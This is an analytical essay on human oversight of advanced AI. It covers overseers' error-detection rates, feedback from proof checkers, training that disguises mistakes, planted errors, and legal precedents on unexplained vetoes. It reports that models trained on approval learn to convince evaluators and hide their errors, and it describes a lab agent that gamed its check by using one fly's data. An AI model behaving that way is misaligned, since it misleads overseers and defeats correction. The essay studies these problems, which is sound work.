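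For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. Because these pairs were unusually clear cases, the 77% figure doesn't show how often an expert can pick the better of any two proposals.

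It also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If two experts are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time. But experts who attended the same programmes and read the same papers probably share some mistakes. If they all favoured fashionable topics, and fashion had nothing to do with quality, they could agree 77% of the time and be right only half the time. The labels can therefore show that a model fails to predict what experts prefer, but not that the experts prefer the better research.

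Some of the models' failures are clear without knowing which proposal was better. For example, swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and one reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the peer reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers judged finished papers, but their scores are still opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems against human experts at choosing experiments. If a system became better at this than the experts, experts who graded it by their own preferences might mark down some choices that were better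 than theirs. The further a system exceeds its overseers, the weaker their agreement with one another is as evidence that their judgments are right.

### Where an overseer could get feedback

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition include good feedback, and kinds of AI work differ greatly in how much of it they provide.

| AI work | What could show an overseer to be wrong | Weakness of the feedback |
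|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker | It works only on proofs that someone has turned into code |
| Computer program | Tests | A faulty program can pass them |
| Bail recommendation | The defendant's later behaviour | There is no result for people the judge jails |
| Research proposal | Carrying out the research | Few people carry out proposals they have rejected |
| Plan for the next 30 years | Events | The results arrive too late to learn from |

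Mathematics offers the best conditions for judging AI output. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours. The cause was a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof-checking software detects. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

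An overseer could judge a proof, run the code and find out the same day whether the judgment was right. The checker also shows which line fails, so an overseer who at first couldn't explain what was wrong might gradually learn to.

The published manuscripts would be poor training material by themselves, though. If all the code passes the checker, an overseer could call all 325 or so proofs sound and have a perfect record without learning anything about errors. OpenAI would have to supply the failed attempts as well. Even then, someone would have to compare the code with the manuscript, because the code can fail through a mistake in translating a sound argument, or pass while proving something slightly different from what the manuscript claims.

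The other 397 or so manuscripts could be used to test whether the skill carries over to work without a checker. Overseers could judge them now, and mathematicians could later turn a random sample into code and score the verdicts. Finding enough mistakes would be difficult, because estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 faulty cases. A system that gets 10% of its answers wrong produces that many in 600 answers, but one that errs once in a thousand answers takes 60,000. If the three withdrawn manuscripts were the only faulty ones, which is unlikely, the test would take over 14,000 manuscripts like these.

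### How a record expires

An AI system may be replaced before an overseer has judged enough of its answers to calibrate their intuition. Baig and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic alone, released over roughly ten months. The cues an overseer learned from an earlier model may not work on a new one, and the overseer might still feel as confident as before.

Detecting a large drop in an overseer's sensitivity takes fewer test cases than measuring that sensitivity precisely. Suppose an overseer used to flag 80% of faulty proofs, and a tester gives them ten proofs by a new model that a checker has already rejected. If their sensitivity were still 80%, they would have less than a 1% chance of flagging four or fewer. If it had fallen to 40%, the chance would be about 63%. A company could therefore run this test with every new model and suspend use of the overseer's old record whenever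 they did badly. Passing would not prove that the record still held, because the test could easily miss a smaller decline.

Training a system against the overseer's reactions is more dangerous than replacing the system, because training can remove the cues that the overseer relies on. In the earlier example, a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the overseer flags 80 of those along with 45 right ones. The company might then train the system so that the overseer flags fewer answers. At best, the system corrects the 80 flagged mistakes, and at worst, it still makes them but without the cues that led the overseer to flag them.

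| | Wrong answers | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| After training that corrects the mistakes | 20 | 0 | 49 |
| After training that disguises them | 100 | 0 | 45 |

The table assumes that the false alarm rate stays at 5%. A manager who counted alarms would see them fall from 125 to fewer than 50 in both cases, and would think the second result slightly better. Wen and colleagues' experiments looked more like the second, since approval rose far more than correctness. In both cases the overseer misses every remaining mistake, so the alarm has become useless.

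A company could avoid using its overseers' verdicts in training, but this might not be enough. In the reading experiments, the models had learned what convinces people in general, and this worked even on evaluators whose ratings had not been used in training. An overseer with unusual reactions may be harder to train against by accident, which is a reason to want overseers who don't all learn from the same cases.

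### How overseers lose their skill

An overseer's skill can also decline while the system stays the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves and ask a person to approve some of their actions. People who approve one request after another begin to do it without much thought and get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. As an automated system improves, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

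Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time and are usually harmless, so the programmers had little reason to drop them. If developers train agents on such approvals, the agents can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval even more likely.

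People may instead adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only offers results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must track as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The paper is an argument, and some of its evidence is indirect, such as developers' descriptions of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. A more convincing study would measure the same overseers' sensitivity and false alarm rate every month on the job.

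One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose would produce such measurements. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output, see whether the overseer catches them, and order a rest or retraining if they don't. Planted errors also provide practice, as long as the overseer is told afterwards which ones they missed.

Planted errors can spoil an overseer's calibration, though. Suppose a system gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and the employer adds ten planted errors to every 1,000 answers. An overseer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would find that about 15% of their flags were correct. On the system's own answers, only about 1.6% of their flags would be correct. The employer can correct this by reporting the two figures separately.

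Ensuring that planted errors resemble real ones is harder. Wen and colleagues tested a type of automatic detector that had been almost perfect at catching programs from a deliberately sabotaged model. It did little better than guessing on the mistakes of a model they had trained on human approval. A human overseer could likewise learn to recognise the employer's planted errors and still miss the system's real ones.

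Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and record their own view before they see the system's. This would suit the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who could assess some calls without a score. Overseers of superhuman proofs can't practise by writing such proofs. They could work on ordinary ones, which might keep them alert to ordinary mistakes, but nobody knows whether that would preserve their intuition for the mistakes of a much better mathematician. The most direct practice would be to keep judging superhuman proofs whose faults a checker has already found, adding new proofs from each new model.

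## Law and philosophy on vetoes given without reasons

A bank's AI system recommends giving a woman a mortgage, but the overseer vetoes it. When she asks why, the overseer says, "It felt wrong." The overseer may have an excellent record, but the woman may still think she deserves a better answer. Philosophers disagree about whether she can fairly demand one. Judges have settled similar disputes about police searches, jury selection and university funding.

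### What an overseer can answer for

T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people are responsible for attitudes that depend on what they take to be good reasons. Anyone can fairly ask a person to defend a belief or a grudge, since the person ought to drop it if there is no good reason for it. Asking someone to defend being hungry makes no sense, because hunger doesn't depend on whether they think there is a good reason for it.

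Angela Smith built on this idea in articles from 2005 and 2012. In one of her examples, a person forgets a close friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget, but the friend can still ask for an explanation, because what people remember usually reflects what they think matters. For Smith, being answerable means being open in principle to such a demand, even if one has nothing useful to say in reply.

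On Smith's view, the applicant's question is fair if the alarm expresses a judgment about her application, even one the overseer can't put into words. The alarm looks like a judgment if it follows applicants' ability to repay, less so if it comes whenever the overseer is hungry. If it does express a judgment, the overseer owes her an answer despite being unable to give one.

David Shoemaker sets a higher standard in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). He thinks people are answerable only if they can weigh reasons against each other, and so can say why they did one thing instead of another. The overseer can't say why they flagged this application instead of the previous one, so they probably aren't answerable for the veto in Shoemaker's sense. But he allows that an attitude can reflect on someone who has no reasons for it. A parent may go on loving a child who has done terrible things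 while seeing no reason to. An overseer's unease about foreign surnames could likewise reveal something about them that they could not defend.

The overseer can say more about why they relied on the feeling. They can cite their scored record, and a critic can examine that answer. If the record comes from business loans or from an earlier version of the AI system, relying on it for a mortgage was a mistake the overseer should have noticed.

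Overseers can also be held responsible for maintaining their skill. In a 1983 article on culpable ignorance, Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor doesn't know the danger, but only because he hasn't read his medical journal. People may blame him for not reading it, whether or not they also blame him for the treatment he gave in ignorance. An overseer who skips the test on a new model, or works through the night before judging 200 applications, is open to the same criticism.

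Good answers about the record and its upkeep could show that the overseer behaved responsibly. But the overseer would give every applicant the same answers, and this applicant wants to know what was wrong with her application.

### Whether the institution can answer instead

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. Under it, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens notes that the actor can be an organisation, which is useful when so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. He and others call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

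The bank could be the actor in Bovens's sense. A regulator could ask why it appointed this overseer, how it tested them, how many sound applications they flag and what happens to those applicants. The bank could answer without the overseer's help, and the regulator could fine it for a bad answer. All of Bovens's conditions would then hold for the bank's policy on vetoes.

They would hold less well for the individual veto, since the bank doesn't know what was wrong with the application either. The bank also has an incentive to be vague about who decided. The overseer can say, "The bank tested me and told me to trust my feelings," and the bank can say, "Our experienced reviewer made the decision." The bank could prevent this by stating in advance that it is responsible for choosing and testing overseers, and that overseers are responsible for following the procedure.

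Somebody at the bank also has to know enough to give those answers. Manheim and Homewood (2025) write in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people need sufficient understanding of a system to oversee it meaningfully. For them, this generally includes understanding its inputs and outputs, its parts, and how it responds to change. They also call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and say that understanding helps provide this ability. The inarticulate overseer detects failures without most of that understanding. If nobody else at the bank has it, the bank can explain why it trusts the overseer, but not how it would fix the system.

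### Hunches in court

*Terry v. Ohio* (1968) is the leading American case on police hunches. Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with decades of experience, noticed two men on a street corner. He couldn't say exactly what had drawn his attention, and testified that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He watched them take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. Suspecting a robbery, he stopped them, patted them down and found guns.

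The Supreme Court upheld the search because of what McFadden saw while watching. It held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and that a "hunch" has no weight. McFadden's hunch was enough for him to start watching the men, which did them no harm, but he needed reasons before he could touch them.

Requiring people to state reasons does not ensure that the reasons are good. New York police made about 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012, and recorded their reasons largely by ticking boxes such as "furtive movements". According to the 2013 judgment in *Floyd v. City of New York*, officers found a weapon in only 1.5% of their frisks. Max Minzner, an American law professor, had proposed in 2009 that judges should also consider how often an officer's past searches had found evidence. Checking success rates in this way would have revealed the problem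 in New York sooner than reading the forms. But an innocent person could not learn from an officer's high success rate why the officer had stopped them.

*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) concerns peremptory challenges, which let American lawyers remove potential jurors without giving a reason. The prosecutor had removed all four Black people from the pool at a Black man's trial, leaving an all-white jury. The Supreme Court ruled that if the circumstances suggest racial discrimination, the prosecutor must give a neutral explanation and the judge must decide whether to believe it. Denying any bad motive isn't enough. Where nothing suggests discrimination, lawyers can still remove jurors on a hunch.

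Lawyers can easily invent neutral explanations for striking a juror. In 1995 the Supreme Court accepted that a prosecutor had met the duty to explain by citing a juror's long hair and beard, and said that the reason need not even be plausible at this stage. Patterns of strikes are harder to explain away. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the court noted that prosecutors had struck 41 of the 42 Black jurors they could have struck over six trials of the same man. Washington State responded to the weakness of stated reasons with a 2018 rule, under which an objection to a juror's demeanour is invalid unless the judge or opposing counsel confirms the behaviour.

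An English court was more tolerant in the *Institute of Dental Surgery* case (1994). A panel of academics had given the institute's research a low rating without explaining why, and the rating reduced the institute's funding. The court held that fairness does not require reasons for a purely academic judgment, noting that a duty to give reasons can force people to articulate "sometimes inexpressible value judgments". It would have required reasons if the decision had affected something like personal liberty, or had looked aberrant. But the judges said they lacked the expertise to tell whether the rating was extraordinary. Nearly anyone reviewing a veto of superhuman mathematics would have the same problem. English courts have since become more willing to require reasons in some fields, including planning.

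*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is even closer to a pure case of an alarm given without reasons, because a police dog raised the alarm. The dog, Aldo, signalled drugs at the door of a truck, and an officer searched the truck. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a dog's satisfactory performance in training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert, provided the defendant can challenge that evidence. The court preferred controlled tests to field records because, in the field, an apparent false alarm may be a response to drugs that somebody has removed, and drugs the dog misses usually go undiscovered.

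| Case | Unexplained judgment | What someone stood to lose | What the court required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terry* | A detective's suspicion | Freedom from a stop and search | Facts the officer can state |
| *Batson* | A lawyer's removal of a juror | A jury chosen without discrimination | A neutral reason, once the circumstances suggest bias |
| *Institute of Dental Surgery* | A panel's rating of research | Funding | No reasons, unless the rating looked aberrant |
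| *Harris* | A dog's alert | Privacy | Evidence of reliability that the defendant can contest |

The seriousness of the loss explains part of the difference between these cases, but it doesn't explain why a detective must state facts when a dog needs only a good test record. One likely reason is that police forces test dogs on hidden drugs but don't test detectives' hunches. A dog also has no theory about who commits crimes, although it may pick up its handler's. The academics had no test scores and gave no reasons, but the funding body had appointed them for their judgment, and nobody had shown grounds to suspect prejudice.

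An overseer who rejects a company's own mathematical proofs is therefore most like the academics. An overseer who blocks mortgages should expect treatment more like *Batson*, because discrimination in lending is a familiar danger. An overseer whose veto would keep someone in jail should have to state facts, as McFadden did. A test record like Aldo's would strengthen the overseer's case in all three jobs, but it should not replace the facts in the jail case.

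### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but generally not those that write proofs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires more than the power to override a system, but it does not require an understanding of how the system reached each output.

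| What the overseer might need | What Article 14 says |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | They must be able to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies |
| Understanding of each output | They must be able to interpret it correctly, but need not follow the reasoning behind it |
| Power to act | They must be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely |
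| Reasons for a veto | Nothing |

The article also says that overseers must be able to stay aware of the danger of relying on the system too much. The provider must supply the system in a form that makes all these abilities possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Commission's first draft was stricter about understanding. It would have had overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021).

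An overseer at the bank who can't explain their judgment could still have everything Article 14 describes. They might know that the system does badly with self-employed applicants, and that a score of 0.9 means a predicted 90% chance of repayment, but have no idea why one application feels wrong. If a system that produces proofs nobody can follow were used for a high-risk purpose, it would be harder to claim that an overseer could interpret its output correctly. They might know what a proof is meant to establish without being able to interpret any of its steps.

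The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations using a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Competence could include a tested ability to spot errors, but the article doesn't require a test. Deployers must also suspend a system and inform its provider and the authorities if they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk. One unexplained alarm about a single mortgage would hardly be enough, but a sudden rise in alarms from a well-tested overseer might be, since the wording doesn't require a diagnosis.

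Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. For systems already on the market by then, the duties begin only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change the wording of either article.

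### What the refused applicant can demand

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision affecting them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

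Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the Omnibus did not change (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether anybody can use the right before December 2027.

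It is also unclear whether Article 86 covers the woman refused a mortgage. The AI system recommended approval, so the bank could argue that it did not refuse her "on the basis of" the output. She could reply that the overseer was reacting to the output, and that the refusal came from a procedure built around it. If the bank won, people would have a right to an explanation when the system rejected them but not when an overseer rejected them on a feeling.

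A 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, gives some idea of what a meaningful explanation involves under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

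According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she must be able to understand the decision and challenge it. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to an authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

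The ruling concerns automated decisions. If an overseer genuinely decides each case, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated, and the GDPR's rules on such decisions may not apply. A bank that added an overseer who cannot give reasons could therefore weaken applicants' right to an explanation.

"Our reviewer felt uneasy" would be a poor explanation by the court's standard, since the applicant couldn't challenge it. Pressing the overseer for a better one could make matters worse, because people sometimes invent reasons for their choices instead of reporting the principle they applied. The bank could instead find out what would have changed the result. It could show the overseer copies of the application with a higher income, a longer work history or a different surname, mixed in with other cases. If the overseer usually stopped objecting when the income rose by £5,000, the applicant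 would learn something she could act on, and if the objections stopped when the surname changed, she would have grounds for a complaint.

### Stops that nobody has to defend

Some dangerous industries encourage people to stop work without first making a case for it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, US regulators required offshore oil companies to give everyone on a rig "stop-work authority". Under the 2013 rule, anyone who sees an imminent danger may stop a task without fear of reprisal, and the people they tell must comply immediately. Work can restart once the person in charge decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and somebody must record that decision in writing. Restarting therefore requires more paperwork than stopping. But the rule defines an imminent danger as one that somebody could reasonably expect to cause serious harm, so it doesn't formally protect a stop made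 for no reason.

Airlines have a similar "no-fault" policy for go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing, climbs away and tries again. The airline won't punish a pilot for going around. Many airlines also expect the pilot at the controls to go around if the other pilot calls for it, and to leave any discussion until later.

These protections exist because people stop too rarely. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that pilots went around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, such as those that are too fast or too high. Pilots can usually state what is wrong with such an approach, so a lack of reasons doesn't explain the low rate. They would presumably be even more reluctant to go around if they had to defend the decision to a manager afterwards. An overseer who could offer only a feeling would need the same protection more than a pilot does.

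A no-fault policy protects people from punishment but still allows the organization to question them. An airline, for example, can ask a pilot what happened and use the answer to improve training. A bank could likewise promise never to discipline an overseer for a single false alarm, while scoring every alarm and retraining any overseer whose false alarm rate rose.

Going around and stopping work are also temporary. A plane usually lands a few minutes later, and a rig resumes drilling once someone has checked it. Martha's Rule works similarly, since the call leads to a review. An overseer's veto of a mortgage, by contrast, may be final.

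### Whether stopping needs less justification than permitting

Defenders of unexplained vetoes can argue that a wrong approval may cause a disaster, whereas a wrong veto only causes delay. Article 14 contains a rule of this kind. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If there are only two reviewers, either can block action by declining to confirm, and the article doesn't ask for an explanation. (It makes exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers two checks disproportionate.)

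The argument depends on how much each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, H the harm of letting a bad case through, and C the harm of stopping a good one. Stopping does more good than harm on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

For the earlier overseer checking a system that gets 10% of its answers wrong, p is 64%, so stopping is worthwhile if H is more than about 0.56 times C. If the system gets one in 1,000 answers wrong, p is 1.6%, and H has to be more than 62 times C. A go-around could easily meet that condition, because a crash is far worse than a short delay, but go-arounds have risks too. The Flight Safety Foundation found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome.

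A mortgage might not meet it. The bank may also underestimate C by counting only its own lost interest. The applicant could lose a house she has spent a year trying to buy, and that loss belongs in C too. An organisation that lets other people bear the losses from its false alarms will tend to raise too many.

An average can also hide which group gets most of the false alarms. In the running example, the overseer wrongly flags 45 of 900 sound cases, or 5%. Suppose these are mortgage applications, 750 from people with familiar surnames and 150 from people with foreign ones. If 15 of the false alarms fall on the first group and 30 on the second, the rates are 2% and 20%. A bank that reported only the overall rate would miss the kind of pattern that made the Supreme Court suspicious in *Flowers*.

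Which decision counts as "stopping" also depends on what the AI system recommended. An overseer's veto sends someone to jail if a bail algorithm recommended release, and frees them if it recommended jail. So a veto doesn't need less justification just because it stops the machine. Someone who is jailed has a stronger claim to reasons than someone who is released, whether the jailing follows the algorithm's recommendation or the overseer's veto. Similarly, switching off a system that controls a patient's breathing could be the most dangerous thing an overseer can do.

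An unexplained stop is easiest to defend when it is short, does little harm and prompts someone else to review the case. American police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but they need probable cause, a stronger basis, to arrest them. A bank could adopt a similar rule, under which an overseer's feeling would hold up a mortgage for three days while another reviewer examined it. After that, the bank would have to approve the mortgage or find a reason to refuse it. On problems beyond human ability, the second reviewer might find nothing, and the rule would then release some bad answers along with the good ones. Keeping the stop in place would be easier to justify if a mistake would be catastrophic, as with a possibly unsafe reactor design, particularly if the people waiting for the reactor could get their electricity elsewhere.

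### Whether to trust the arrangement at all

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, criticized the practice of requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He surveyed 41 such policies and found two main flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He also proposed that the public be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

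Green's requirement for evidence would favour an overseer who has a good record but can't explain their vetoes over an eloquent one whom nobody has tested. Article 14 might do the opposite, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't mention sensitivity or false alarm rates. On its wording, a bank might find it easier to defend an overseer who had completed a training course than one who caught 80% of the errors but couldn't say how. Green's other criticism applies to both overseers, since an excellent record at catching errors could become an excuse for using a system that makes too many.

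Johann Laux, a legal scholar, proposed in 2023 that institutions plan for overseers to be incompetent or badly motivated. He calls this "institutionalised distrust" and borrows its principles from democratic government, where voters don't have to trust politicians because elections and courts restrain them. His six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

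Most of these could work for overseers who can't explain their vetoes. A periodical mandate might expire whenever the developers release a new model, and the overseer would have to pass a new test to keep the job. Collective decisions could mean asking several overseers trained on different cases. Limited competence could mean letting overseers delay an application but not refuse it. Justification is the hardest to satisfy, since the bank can justify using the overseer but not the particular veto. Courts would also have trouble reviewing a veto given without reasons, unless they were willing to examine test results, as in *Harris*.

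Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, agree that a human in the loop is not enough. They argue that overseers of AI agents need to know enough about the system, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide the chance to intervene and neglect the rest, but a pause button is of little use to someone who can't see what the agent has been doing or judge when to stop it. Their framework doesn't seem to allow for the inarticulate overseer, who can tell when to pause the system but not what it has done.

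Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory suggests why it matters to know what the system has done. Scientists asked an AI agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent instead used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. If an overseer had felt uneasy about this run, scoring the alarm by the final answer would have marked it as false, and the scientists would have had to check the method to see that the overseer was right.

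Passi and Singh also warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused. They want builders and deployers of AI systems to share the responsibility, and deployers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. An overseer who works by feeling is especially exposed if they don't object to a faulty design and a disaster follows, because they can say only that the design felt fine. But an employer who has measured the overseer's sensitivity at 80% knows that the overseer will miss about 20 of every 100 faulty designs. The employer accepted those misses by relying on the overseer anyway, and should answer for them unless the overseer was careless.
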